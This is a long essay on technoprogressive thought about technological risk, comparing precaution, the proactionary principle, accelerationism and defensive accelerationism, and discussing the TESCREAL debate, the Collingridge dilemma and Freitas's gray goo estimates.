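Rubin (2008), a critic of transhumanism, quoted Bostrom's line about a nonnegotiable requirement in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* and remarked that a project that has to wait for global security "could wait a very long time indeed". The same difficulty applies to any technology, because no number of successful trials proves that it will never cause a disaster, and new uses bring new hazards. Requiring such proof would have ruled out vaccines and electricity.

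This refutes the demand that people finish all safety work first. It is a weak objection to the other meanings, because they rule out only "unacceptable" risks and because doing without a technology is also dangerous. Doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects when the disease is worse. If only the new option has to be proven safe, the people who die under the old one are not counted.

Decisions can also respond to evidence that falls well short of proof. In one of his 2026 models, Bostrom imagined a decision-maker who at first has no idea whether a system's chance of causing catastrophe is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, and its chance of failing equals the remaining risk. A system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone therefore passes nine times out of ten. Such tests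 are poor and can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still improved the expected outcome, because the decision-maker launched earlier after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. Bostrom noted that the tests would be useless if the people in charge were unwilling to change their plans in response to the results.

This reply requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. The formula for existing people can permit a launch at a 19 per cent risk. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and called any such estimate very speculative. Most voters would probably find both numbers appalling. Somebody must also decide who has to supply the evidence, a burden that the precautionary and proactionary principles place on opposite sides. Bostrom thought that rules allowing deployment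 only once a system met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that sensible criteria could be difficult to write precisely enough in practice.

### Survival as an excuse

If survival outranks everything else, a government could use it to justify almost any restriction, including permanent surveillance or a ban on whole fields of science. The arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste* implies that it would be right to withhold a treatment that could save 55 million people this year if doing so cut the chance of extinction by slightly more than one in a billion. Nobody can measure a change that small, so critics could never disprove an official's claim to have achieved it.

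The definition of existential risk covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential, including a world tyranny that could never be overthrown. Anyone who ranks existential safety first therefore has to consider the danger that controls on technology might produce such a tyranny. Bostrom did this in 2026 when he listed ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. Enforcing the pause might require a control apparatus that moves the world toward totalitarianism. An exemption for national security might push the work into military programmes with less democratic oversight. A short moratorium might become a permanent ban, since each new group of decision-makers could find its own reasons to say "not today".

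But the definition covers only permanent losses. Fifty years of censorship, or the imprisonment of a few thousand innocent scientists, would not drastically reduce humanity's long-term potential, so an absolute ranking would allow either in exchange for a tiny gain in safety. Objecting to them requires a principle that isn't based on survival. In *Transhumanist Values*, that principle is individual choice, at least for enhancement. In Carrico's definition, it is that decisions belong to legitimate and accountable authorities, whom citizens can question and remove.

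Democratic control is only a partial remedy, since a frightened majority can vote for cruel or useless measures. But it at least forces officials to justify their claims to be reducing risk, and it allows a later majority to reverse a mistake. Technoprogressives also don't need the absolute ranking. Treder's rule gives survival great weight but still lets them reject a restriction that sacrifices many lives or liberties for an undetectable reduction in risk.

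## How the position differs from technological optimism and from precaution

Technoprogressives disagree both with people who expect technology to turn out well if nobody interferes and with people who would keep a new technology off the market until its maker has proved it harmless. Looking back on the 2014 Declaration in *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective*, Hughes placed the movement between "right-wing futurists and left-wing Luddites". Some critics think this middle position is too unstable to last. Others think that cautious and reckless futurists want the same future, so their differences hardly matter.

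### Two kinds of optimism

Technological optimism can mean the belief that technology could greatly improve human life, or the belief that it will do so without much help. Edward Jenner's vaccine of 1796 could in principle have ended smallpox, but people went on dying of it until governments jointly ran a campaign that eradicated it in the late 1970s. Of these two kinds of optimist, only the first had good reason to call for such a campaign.

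Technoprogressives are optimistic only about human potential. Hughes has long described his own side as techno-optimist. In a passage that Carrico quoted in *james hughes flogs for robot cult*, Hughes defined technoprogressivism as "the left-of-center varieties of techno-optimism and transhumanism". In his address to the London conference in September 2026, he still called technoprogressives "unapologetically techno-optimistic about human potential", but he called the claim that profit-driven progress corrects itself or automatically does good a "dangerous lie".

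*Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010) makes the fullest argument against trusting progress. Most Enlightenment thinkers believed in both reason and the inevitability of progress, and Hughes argued that the first belief undermines the second. In 1795 the Marquis de Condorcet wrote that human improvement would vary in speed but never go backwards, barring a general cataclysm. Science does not support this claim. As T. H. Huxley pointed out in 1888, evolution can lead downward as well as upward, depending on conditions, and humans could die out as many other species have.

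Hughes thought that transhumanists had inherited both beliefs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected technology to keep accelerating, as it had through wars and depressions, until humans merged with machines, while Bostrom catalogued ways humanity might end. The split did not follow political lines exactly. Max More, the libertarian founder of the Extropy Institute, made "Perpetual Progress" his first principle, but he meant it as a goal and distrusted all arguments from inevitability.

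Safety work is unnecessary if a good outcome is guaranteed and useless if catastrophe is. Hughes had found both kinds of certainty among people who expected a technological singularity, along with a near-magical faith that one particular project would save everyone. He recommended what the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci called "optimism of the will and pessimism of the intellect". The claim that societies must control risk before they can have enhancement assumes that the outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do.

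Hughes was less careful in 2026, when he denied that progress is inevitable but then said that, without democratic mobilisation and regulation, innovation "inevitably concentrates power". Taken literally, this is fatalism about markets, and it is probably false, since cheap printing and the bicycle made ordinary people more independent without much help from regulators. His position requires only the weaker claim that markets are not guaranteed to correct the harm they cause.

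### The objection that the middle will not hold

In March 2010 The New Atlantis, an American journal critical of transhumanism, replied to Hughes's essay on its blog. It welcomed the essay as an antidote to libertarian transhumanism but complained that Hughes had not explained why fatalism attracts so many transhumanists. The journal's explanation was that they define progress negatively, as the removal of limits. Max More wanted to remove political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, but did not describe what people should do once free of them. The journal argued that if removing limits is the whole aim, every danger is just an annoying obstacle, and Hughes's pessimism of the intellect will never inspire anyone for long. It considered the 2009 Transhumanist Declaration, which Hughes had offered as an improvement, a generic list of duties that any society has.

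The complaint about the Declaration is fair. But controlling the worst risks does not require a shared account of the good, because people who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree that extinction or permanent tyranny would be terrible. Such an account matters more for smaller risks. Nobody can decide whether a better memory is worth a slight chance of brain damage without some idea of what the memory is for. Technoprogressives leave that question partly to individuals and partly to democratic debate, which is a procedure for reaching an answer but does not supply one.

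The journal's prediction has proved partly right. Hughes and the people who came to hear him in London still held the middle position sixteen years later. Outside that small circle, the most vocal futurists of the 2020s have expected AI either to save the world or to kill everyone.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the rule that scientific uncertainty about serious harm is no reason to postpone protective measures. Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* traces it to early nineteenth-century German forestry and the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which called on each generation to leave the next a comparable supply of wood. Versions of the precautionary principle differ enough that someone could reasonably accept one and reject another.

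The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It applies only to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for "cost-effective measures". It stops a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but does not specify who must prove what. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however slight, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest wording Max More collected would permit no new technology until science had proved that no harm would result.

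Critics say the precautionary principle ignores what people lose by waiting. The OECD records this complaint along with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning about a "paralysing effect". Sunstein reasoned that withholding a technology also creates uncertain risks, so a rule against all such risks forbids both using the technology and withholding it. This is a good argument against the strong version of the principle. It applies much less to the Rio version, because governments can count the harm a restriction does when they decide whether the restriction is cost-effective. But they do not have to count that harm, since "cost-effective" can also mean the cheapest way of reaching a level of protection that somebody has already chosen.

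Technoprogressives can accept the weak version of the precautionary principle without changing anything else they believe. They also agree with the Wingspread statement's call for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected. They cannot accept the demand for proof of harmlessness.

### Max More's proactionary principle

The proactionary principle is More's rule that the freedom to innovate is the default and that restrictions must be justified by evidence and by counting the costs of delay. It came out of an online summit that the Extropy Institute held in 2004, and More published the best-known version as *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). The text promises nine component principles and then lists ten. Several of them are ordinary good practice, such as disclosing how a forecast was made, hearing from everyone affected, and setting a date for reviewing each decision.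 Others clearly favour innovation:

- The burden of proof falls on those who propose a restriction.
- Decision-makers count the benefits that people lose when they abandon a technology.
- Natural risks count the same as technological ones.
- Known threats take priority over hypothetical ones.
- A restriction is worth considering only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and it must be in proportion to that harm.

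More argued that if earlier societies had applied precaution widely, people would have no chlorinated water, electricity, X-rays or travel beyond walking distance. This may be true of the strict version, but it does not support his conclusion that all versions were inadequate. A government following the Rio wording could have chlorinated its water, since cholera was a much better established danger than chlorine.

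Two of More's rules would improve almost any system of regulation. Treating natural and technological risks equally prevents an official from ignoring people who die of a disease while a cure awaits approval, and a fixed review date makes it harder for a temporary ban to become permanent by neglect. The rule about known threats is more troublesome, because nobody has ever observed a technology causing human extinction, so that danger stays hypothetical until it is too late. More also gave irreversible harm priority over temporary harm, which would give extinction risk more weight, but he did not explain which rule takes precedence when they conflict.

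He was also reluctant to let governments decide. In an article for a Terasem journal, More recommended industry standards, self-regulation and published scorecards, and wrote that regulatory agencies, "if involved", should follow his principle. He feared that a global regulator would impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone. Technoprogressives would answer that companies are poor judges of risks they do not bear. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observed that how much knowledge people demand before acting likely depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Companies that profit from fossil fuels gain by acting sooner and fixing problems later, while people whose water might be contaminated gain by waiting. A burden of proof therefore protects one group's interests over another's, so it matters who assigns it.

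### Accelerationism

Accelerationism is the view that technology should advance as fast as possible and that markets will correct its harms. The critic Noys (2025) recalled in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that he originally coined the word for a cultural movement that wanted to use technology to move society beyond capitalism. He thought this movement had mostly faded. The present version strongly favours capitalism. It took shape online in 2022 as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and its main theorist is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos".

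*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in October 2023, is the most famous statement of this view. Andreessen wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, including those caused by technology. He described preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down as a form of murder, and he named existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas behind a long campaign to demoralise society. More had asked innovators to assess risks in a structured way, whereas Andreessen treats risk management itself as part of the problem.

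*‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a Truthdig article by the philosopher Émile Torres, separates two arguments that accelerationists use against regulation. The first is that AI poses almost no existential risk (Verdon put the probability at "zero or near zero"), so regulation would only delay the benefits. The second is that even if the danger were real, markets would handle it better than governments. Accelerationists want companies to publish their models openly so that, if one AI system turned out to be hostile, a thousand good ones could stop it.

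The second argument is more interesting because it does not depend on a forecast. It works where defending is about as easy as attacking. For example, a bank can hire its own hackers to find weaknesses before criminals do. But if a careless laboratory releases an engineered virus, other laboratories cannot take it back, however careful they are, and competition gives each of them a reason to spend less on containment. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each technology, but accelerationists usually make it about technology in general.

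By early 2025 IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* was complaining that "laissez-faire accelerationism" had suddenly become fashionable. In 2026 opponents described the movement as close to power. Hughes listed "libertarian accelerationism governed by tech oligarchs" among the political models now competing with social democracy, and Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, wrote of a "cult of AI" whose billionaire members were dismantling the institutions that protect everyone else. Both accounts should be read with caution because they come from opponents, and Maréchal's cult also includes people who fear AI and want to slow it down. The wealth and political access of leading accelerationists are good evidence of influence, but they do not show that any government has adopted their rule as a whole.

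### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to this debate in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done far more good than harm and that delay usually does harm. But he thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. His "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, would speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He also preferred tools that work without a central authority, because he worried that a world government strong enough to control every dangerous technology would itself be dangerous.

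This approach addresses the problem of the careless laboratory. If air filters and rapid vaccines are good enough, a released virus does less damage and society can tolerate more experiment. The approach works less well when no defence is available in time, and Buterin treated advanced AI as a case that calls for special care. In a follow-up essay of January 2025, he proposed legal liability for AI's users, deployers and developers. If liability proved too weak, he would consider a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, which an accelerationist in Andreessen's sense could hardly accept.

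| Position | Default | Burden of proof | Who decides | Do the costs of delay count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong precaution | Hold back | Innovator must show that there is no harm | Public authorities, with those affected | No |
| Weak precaution | Protect early, despite uncertainty | Not specified | Governments | Partly, through cost-effectiveness |
| Proactionary principle | Go ahead | Whoever wants a restriction | Innovators and users; regulators only "if involved" | Yes, fully |
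| Accelerationism | Go ahead as fast as possible | Whoever wants to slow down | Markets | Yes, and they outweigh almost everything |
| Defensive accelerationism | Go ahead, with protective technology first | Heavier for technology that helps attackers | Many independent builders and users; governments for extreme cases | Yes |
| Technoprogressivism | Go ahead as fast as is safe | Innovator must show reasonable safety before release | Accountable democratic bodies | Yes, and so does who bears them |

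### A memory implant under each rule

Suppose a company has developed a brain implant that improves memory. It has tested the device on 400 healthy adults for two years. They remember about a fifth more than before, and none has been seriously harmed. Nobody knows what the implant does to a brain after ten years.

The trial is good news, but it does not rule out a small risk of serious harm. None of the 400 participants suffered serious harm within two years, which gives 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate over that period is below about 3 in 400, or 0.75 per cent. If a million people had the implant, up to about 7,500 could still suffer serious harm in that time. The trial did not measure harm that starts later.

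Under strong precaution, the company may not sell the implant. Even if it followed its volunteers for another eight years, someone could still ask about the effects at year twenty, so a literal reading might keep the device off the market for good. The weak principle was written for the environment, but its reasoning also applies to the implant. Lasting brain damage would be serious and irreversible, so missing evidence does not justify failing to take affordable precautions, such as keeping a register of users and guaranteeing free removal. A government could follow this rule and still allow sales.

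Under More's principle, anyone who objects would have to show that long-term harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and with no data beyond two years they probably could not. The company would publish its results, adults would choose for themselves, anyone injured would receive compensation, and somebody would review the decision after a few years. An accelerationist would see little reason to have waited two years, and would expect bad publicity and competing products to drive out a harmful device. That correction works slowly when the harm takes ten years to appear, and the company may no longer exist by then.

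Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc) gives no strong reason to delay a memory implant, because the implant does not help anyone attack a city. But a device that records or alters memories would be a tempting target for criminals and governments, so a defensive accelerationist would probably ask whether outsiders can inspect its software and whether the owner can disconnect it from the company.

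Technoprogressives would give the decision to a public regulator that can demand evidence and be held to account by voters. They would not necessarily allow the technology later than More would. The IEET's agenda calls for clinical rules to be "liberalized and streamlined, especially for enhancement and longevity therapies", so a technoprogressive might support provisional approval now if the company had to track every user for ten years and pay for removals. Another might want five-year results first. Both positions are consistent with Treder's rule of going as fast as is safe.

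They also disagree about whether people should be able to use treatments before a regulator approves them. In *Technoprogressive Worldbuilding*, Hughes and McDermant discussed the "right to try" unapproved treatments, using the example of Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who experiments on his own body. They weighed control over one's own body against the argument for regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration, which is that people cannot give informed consent to a treatment when nobody has gathered the information. Someone who buys an unapproved implant privately takes the same risk as someone who receives one in a monitored study, but may not produce the evidence that the study would.

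Universal access also creates a problem that the other positions don't have. If a health service gives the implant to everyone at once and harm appears in the tenth year, everyone is at risk. A gradual release would limit the damage, but some people would get better memories years before others. If price decides who goes first, the rich get both the early benefits and the early risks. A lottery among volunteers would share both more fairly, but many willing people would have to wait.

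Technoprogressivism and the proactionary principle could therefore lead to the same launch date for this implant. They would still differ over who sets the date, who pays for follow-up and who can afford the device. Their launch dates would differ more for a technology that could harm people who never chose to use it, because compensation and personal choice protect those people much less.

### Whether the cautious and the accelerationists share one ideology

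The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres believe such differences distract from a deeper agreement. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism adds settling and re-engineering the universe to the transhumanist programme. Rationalism here means the community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

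The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, has a page on the paper called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. It summarises the paper's argument that the ideals behind the race to build AGI come from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people building it, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres also argued that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because it has no specific purpose to be tested against.

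In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru in 2023, Torres described two schools within the TESCREAL bundle, accelerationists and "doomers". Both imagine people becoming digital and immortal and spreading through space, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Torres later wrote for Truthdig that on a five-foot map of ideologies the two would be about an inch apart, with researchers who study AI's present harms three feet away. The two sides' writings offer some support for this. Verdon and the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill both warn that technological stagnation is dangerous, and both want a large civilisation beyond Earth. Andreessen embraced the TESCREAL label, and his Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList" (Torres, 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest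 AI Dreams and Nightmares*).

Technoprogressives are among the accused. Most of them are transhumanists, and Hughes founded the IEET with Bostrom, whom Torres treats as a central figure in the bundle. Torres was once close to them. In December 2009 the IEET published an essay in which Torres attacked the belief in inevitable progress but still defended transhumanism, both on moral grounds and as less dangerous than trying to give up technology. Three months later, Hughes praised the criticism but found the conclusion uninspiring.

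Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh replied in an essay called *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and repeated the argument on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They argued that the acronym works like a left-wing conspiracy theory because it presents philosophies with incompatible tenets as a single force. The history of transhumanism partly supports them. The Extropy Institute and Hughes wanted opposite things from the state, and the IEET's summer course traces its own ideas partly to the Bolshevik philosopher Alexander Bogdanov. But "conspiracy theory" is too strong for a paper that rests largely on published statements and open affiliations. Torres has also denied that everyone who identifies with one of the seven movements is a TESCREAList, and exempts effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare.

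Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* was a more careful reply. It conceded that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay kills, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would rightly notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, but it still matters enormously to Americans which one wins. Brennan also thought the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists was about facts, since anyone who thought AI might cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it more than about climate change.

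The way risk estimates affect the case for delay supports Brennan. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent may support several years of delay, while someone with the same values and hopes for the future who puts it at zero can never support any. A small difference on Torres's map can therefore be the difference between an international ban and no regulation at all. It would be odd to call that superficial, especially as Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research and so agrees with Yudkowsky about the most urgent decision.

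The argument from ancestry is weaker still as an objection to controlling risk, because an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. A warning about engineered viruses is no less accurate for having come from a transhumanist. Julian Huxley was a prominent eugenicist, and a movement that owes him its name should be careful about whose abilities it calls deficient. But some of the links to eugenics are in dispute. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by an effective altruist, traces effective altruism to MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord and denies that it came out of eugenics.

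The objection about consent still stands. Accelerationists and many cautious futurists argue much more about how to reach a posthuman future safely than about whether other people want one. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, described a San Francisco symposium whose topic was AI as a "worthy successor" to humankind. Someone who objects to humankind having a successor would still object if that successor could be built safely.

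Technoprogressives have a better reply to this than either camp, because their definition gives the decision to accountable authorities rather than to founders or experts. But the reply depends on their willingness to accept votes they lose. If a well-informed public voted to allow treatments for dementia but forbid memory implants for healthy people, a technoprogressive could campaign to reverse the decision but would have to obey it in the meantime. Carrico's original definition seems to require this. The 2014 Declaration is less clear. It begins from individual self-determination and treats enhancement as part of humanity's emancipation, so a transhumanist who emphasizes those ideas might regard the vote as a violation of rights.

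## Whether technological risks can be foreseen in time

Treder's rule, to go as fast as is safe, helps a regulator only if somebody can tell beforehand which technologies are dangerous. To do that, somebody has to name the harm, describe how the technology would cause it, and estimate how likely it is, all while people can still change the technology without too much expense or disruption.

Nobody identified the harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in time. Chemists working for General Motors developed them in 1928 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. By the time Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 how CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the chemicals were already in refrigerators and spray cans around the world. Governments did not agree to cut production until 1987.

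### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Drawing a black ball from an urn is a risk if one ball in a hundred is known to be black, and uncertain if the urn contains some black balls but nobody knows how many. If nobody knows what is in the urn, the uncertainty is radical. All three apply to the memory implant. The two-year trial gives a rough upper limit on the rate of serious harm within two years. Brain damage after ten years is a foreseeable harm, but nobody can yet estimate its probability. The implant may also have effects that nobody has thought of.

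*Not Too Risky. How to Take a Reasonable Stance on Human Enhancement* (2022) uses Knight's distinction against bioconservatives such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama. In its simplest technical sense, a risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the expected damage. The paper argues that opponents of enhancement often predict catastrophic and irreversible harm without giving data for either the probability or the damage. It traces this habit to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that when people cannot predict a technology's effects, they should listen to the worse forecast. Jonas excused false alarms in advance, writing of the alarmists that "to have been wrong may be their merit". The paper calls his reasoning a boomerang argument, because if nobody can predict the effects, there are no grounds for the worse forecast either.

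That is a little unfair to Jonas. His rule is for choices where a mistake would be final, and it applies even if disaster is only possible. But it has the problem Sunstein found in strong precaution. A ban can also end in disaster, so people can't use the rule to decide which prophecy to heed.

Demanding numbers also has limits, because there are no accident statistics for a machine that does not exist. *Not Too Risky* accepts that estimates of existential risk depend on subjective judgement, and cites work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg on the chance that a risk calculation is mistaken. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the calculated figure.

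### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. They learn the effects by using it widely, but by then factories, jobs, laws and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. More research does not solve this, because much of the missing knowledge comes only from wide use.

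*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. Control here includes legal authority and the ability to build political support as well as technical skill. In the case of leaded petrol, the people who issued early warnings had most of the foresight they needed but could not stop the companies that sold it. The fuel went on sale in the United States in 1923, workers died making the additive in 1924, and public health specialists warned of wider poisoning in 1925. Drivers in at least one country, Algeria, could still buy it in 2021.

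Since people will make mistakes, Collingridge wanted them to choose technologies that make mistakes easy to discover and correct, rather than try harder to predict. That means small steps, decisions spread among many people, flexible designs and quick feedback. He distrusted projects that commit a society for decades before anyone can learn from them, such as large nuclear power stations. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reconsider his work as a contribution to current debates about responsible innovation.

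Collingridge's approach is good advice for most enhancements, including a memory implant that a surgeon can remove. It is much less useful where one mistake could be permanent, since people cannot learn by trial and error if an error kills everyone. For those technologies, it gives a reason not to start unless someone can foresee the danger.

The political scientist David Guston, of Arizona State University, tried to make better use of the early period. His "anticipatory governance" is a society-wide capacity to manage new technologies while this is still possible. It has three parts: thinking through several plausible futures without relying on any one of them, involving the public early, and having social scientists work alongside researchers in the laboratory, where small design choices are still open. Guston compared anticipation to physical exercise, which prepares people for exertions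 they have not predicted. In 2008 his centre helped run citizens' panels on nanotechnology and human enhancement at six sites in the United States.

This approach is close to what technoprogressives want, because it involves the public before a technology is entrenched. But a capacity that nobody has yet had to use is hard to measure, and a citizens' panel cannot make a company change its design.

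### The gray goo calculation

Molecular nanotechnology is the best test of foresight among transhumanists, because people began studying its worst danger decades before anyone could build it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines that would assemble products atom by atom and could copy themselves. He warned that a tough, omnivorous replicator might escape from a laboratory and reduce the living world to dust within days. This became known as the "gray goo" problem.

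*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was a first attempt to quantify "ecophagy", the eating of the environment by self-replicating machines. Freitas thought the smallest machine capable of this would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. It might copy itself in 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria take about 15 minutes. All living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines.

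If nothing slows the growth, the mass of machines after time *t* is M₀e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the copying time. Growing from one machine to the full mass takes ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 76, copying times. With a copying time of 100 seconds, that is 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

Freitas then looked for things that would slow the machines down.

| Limit | Estimated effect | What would weaken the limit |
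|---|---|---|
| Machines drift on the wind at 10 metres a second | About a month to cover the Earth from one place | Releasing them at a million sites, which cuts the time to 40 minutes |
| Some elements are scarce, especially sulphur | Copying takes up to 41 times longer | Designs that need less of them |
| Building each kilogram gives off about 100 megajoules of heat | About 20 months, if the machines warm the Earth by only 4 °C | Far more efficient chemistry, for which no design existed |

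Heat is the most important limit because it applies even to a deliberate attack from many places. Machines that copied themselves at full speed would boil the water around them and burn their own food. Slower ones would still warm the planet enough for satellites to detect. Freitas concluded that defenders would have time to respond.

Two corrections to the calculation reduce the figure of 20 months to four or five. The figure covers only the last doubling of the machines, and the earlier doublings at the same temperature would together take about as long again. But the calculation also allows 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although Freitas himself estimated that less than a quarter of that matter could become machines, and half of those machines would already exist before the last doubling. In *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, a message to a mailing list that May, McCluskey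 (2000) questioned the limit itself. He objected that Freitas had assumed the machines would release all their heat in a way that forced them to work at higher temperatures.

Freitas also considered replicators that do not eat living things at first. The most alarming is "gray dust", which would float in the air, live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and could grow from one machine to block out the sun in about two days. If defenders noticed only when it blocked 1 per cent of the light, they would have three and a half hours left. More sensitive dust monitors might give earlier warning. Freitas proposed clearing the dust with a fleet of defensive nanorobots, launched from a million sites, that would sweep the whole atmosphere with a fine net. The reassuring conclusion therefore depends on defenders already having nanotechnology as advanced as the attackers'. In a later book, *Kinematic Self-Replicating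 Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle acknowledge that such defences would take significant effort to build.

### What the exercise achieved

Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-roaming, non-biological replicators, while letting computer simulations continue. He also wanted satellite monitoring for unexplained hot spots and a long-term research programme on defences.

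The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler had co-founded, was working on guidelines at the same time, based on a workshop and years of discussion among its members. Under the draft of June 2000, developers were not to make artificial replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The institute preferred that researchers regulate themselves, citing the American guidelines on recombinant DNA from the 1970s, and left open whether further controls would be necessary. Jacobstein (2006) was still revising the text six years later in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*.

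The comparison with recombinant DNA is imperfect. Biologists in the 1970s could already join genes from different species, so guidelines changed what they did in the laboratory. In 2000 nobody knew how to build the replicators that the Foresight Institute wanted to restrict, and no one has released one since. The institute's guidelines have therefore never been tested in practice, and nobody can credit them with preventing a disaster.

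Some of the work was still good. Freitas replaced a vague fear with a mechanism that other people could check and dispute. He also corrected Drexler, arguing that such machines would take long, deliberate effort to create and were very unlikely to result from an accident. That moved attention from careless laboratories to malicious programmers. The designers also found a simple safeguard, the "broadcast architecture", in which machines receive their instructions from outside and cannot replicate on their own. But neither Freitas nor the Foresight Institute could say how likely it was that anyone would ever build a replicator, so the danger remained an uncertainty in Knight's sense.

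Meanwhile, a simpler kind of nanotechnology came into use in coatings, cosmetics and electronics. Its main hazard was that some very small particles might be toxic, a risk unrelated to self-replication.

The direct cost was probably small: some workshops, a set of guidelines and the time of a few researchers. The greater possible harm was alarm. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) records that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Fukuyama had joined the computer scientist Bill Joy in calling for a halt to the technology. Ordinary nanotechnology still became a large industry, so there is little sign that the fear did it lasting damage. How much attention the concern diverted is harder to assess, and this became a separate dispute.

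### Nordmann's "if and then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argued that much of the ethics of nanotechnology relies on misleading conditional sentences. These begin with a remote possibility, such as "if people could stop ageing", and end with a duty that seems to apply now, such as deciding who has a right to the treatment, as though the possibility were already established. In the extreme case, this reasoning treats a person who merely doubts that research will conquer ageing as an accomplice to murder.

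Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, complained mainly that people who make such arguments treat what the laws of physics allow as something engineers could build, and that they waste scarce ethical concern on "incredible futures" while existing technologies go unexamined. *Against nanoethics*, a sympathetic post on the blog Soft Machines, describes this second problem as an opportunity cost. Nordmann's example of a neglected technology was deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods at the flick of a switch. He contrasted this approach with the response to global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

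Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should work on whatever would do most to protect or promote what is valuable, however speculative the topic. She argued that a sufficiently terrible outcome can deserve preparation even if it is unlikely, and that if ethicists avoided speculative cases, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their research might lead. Arithmetic can support her argument, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million deaths on average, more than almost any present harm. But the calculation requires an estimate of the probability, and nobody could give one for gray goo. Even a large danger justifies early work only if that work could reduce it.

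Nordmann's sense of what was incredible has not held up very well. He criticised the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants, which suggested that totally paralysed patients might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Patients had progressed from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, and Nordmann saw no trend towards natural speech in this. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The prediction was some years too optimistic, but it would have misled a planner less than ignoring it would have. Nordmann could fairly answer that these devices read attempts to speak rather than thoughts, and that they restore an ability without enhancing anyone.

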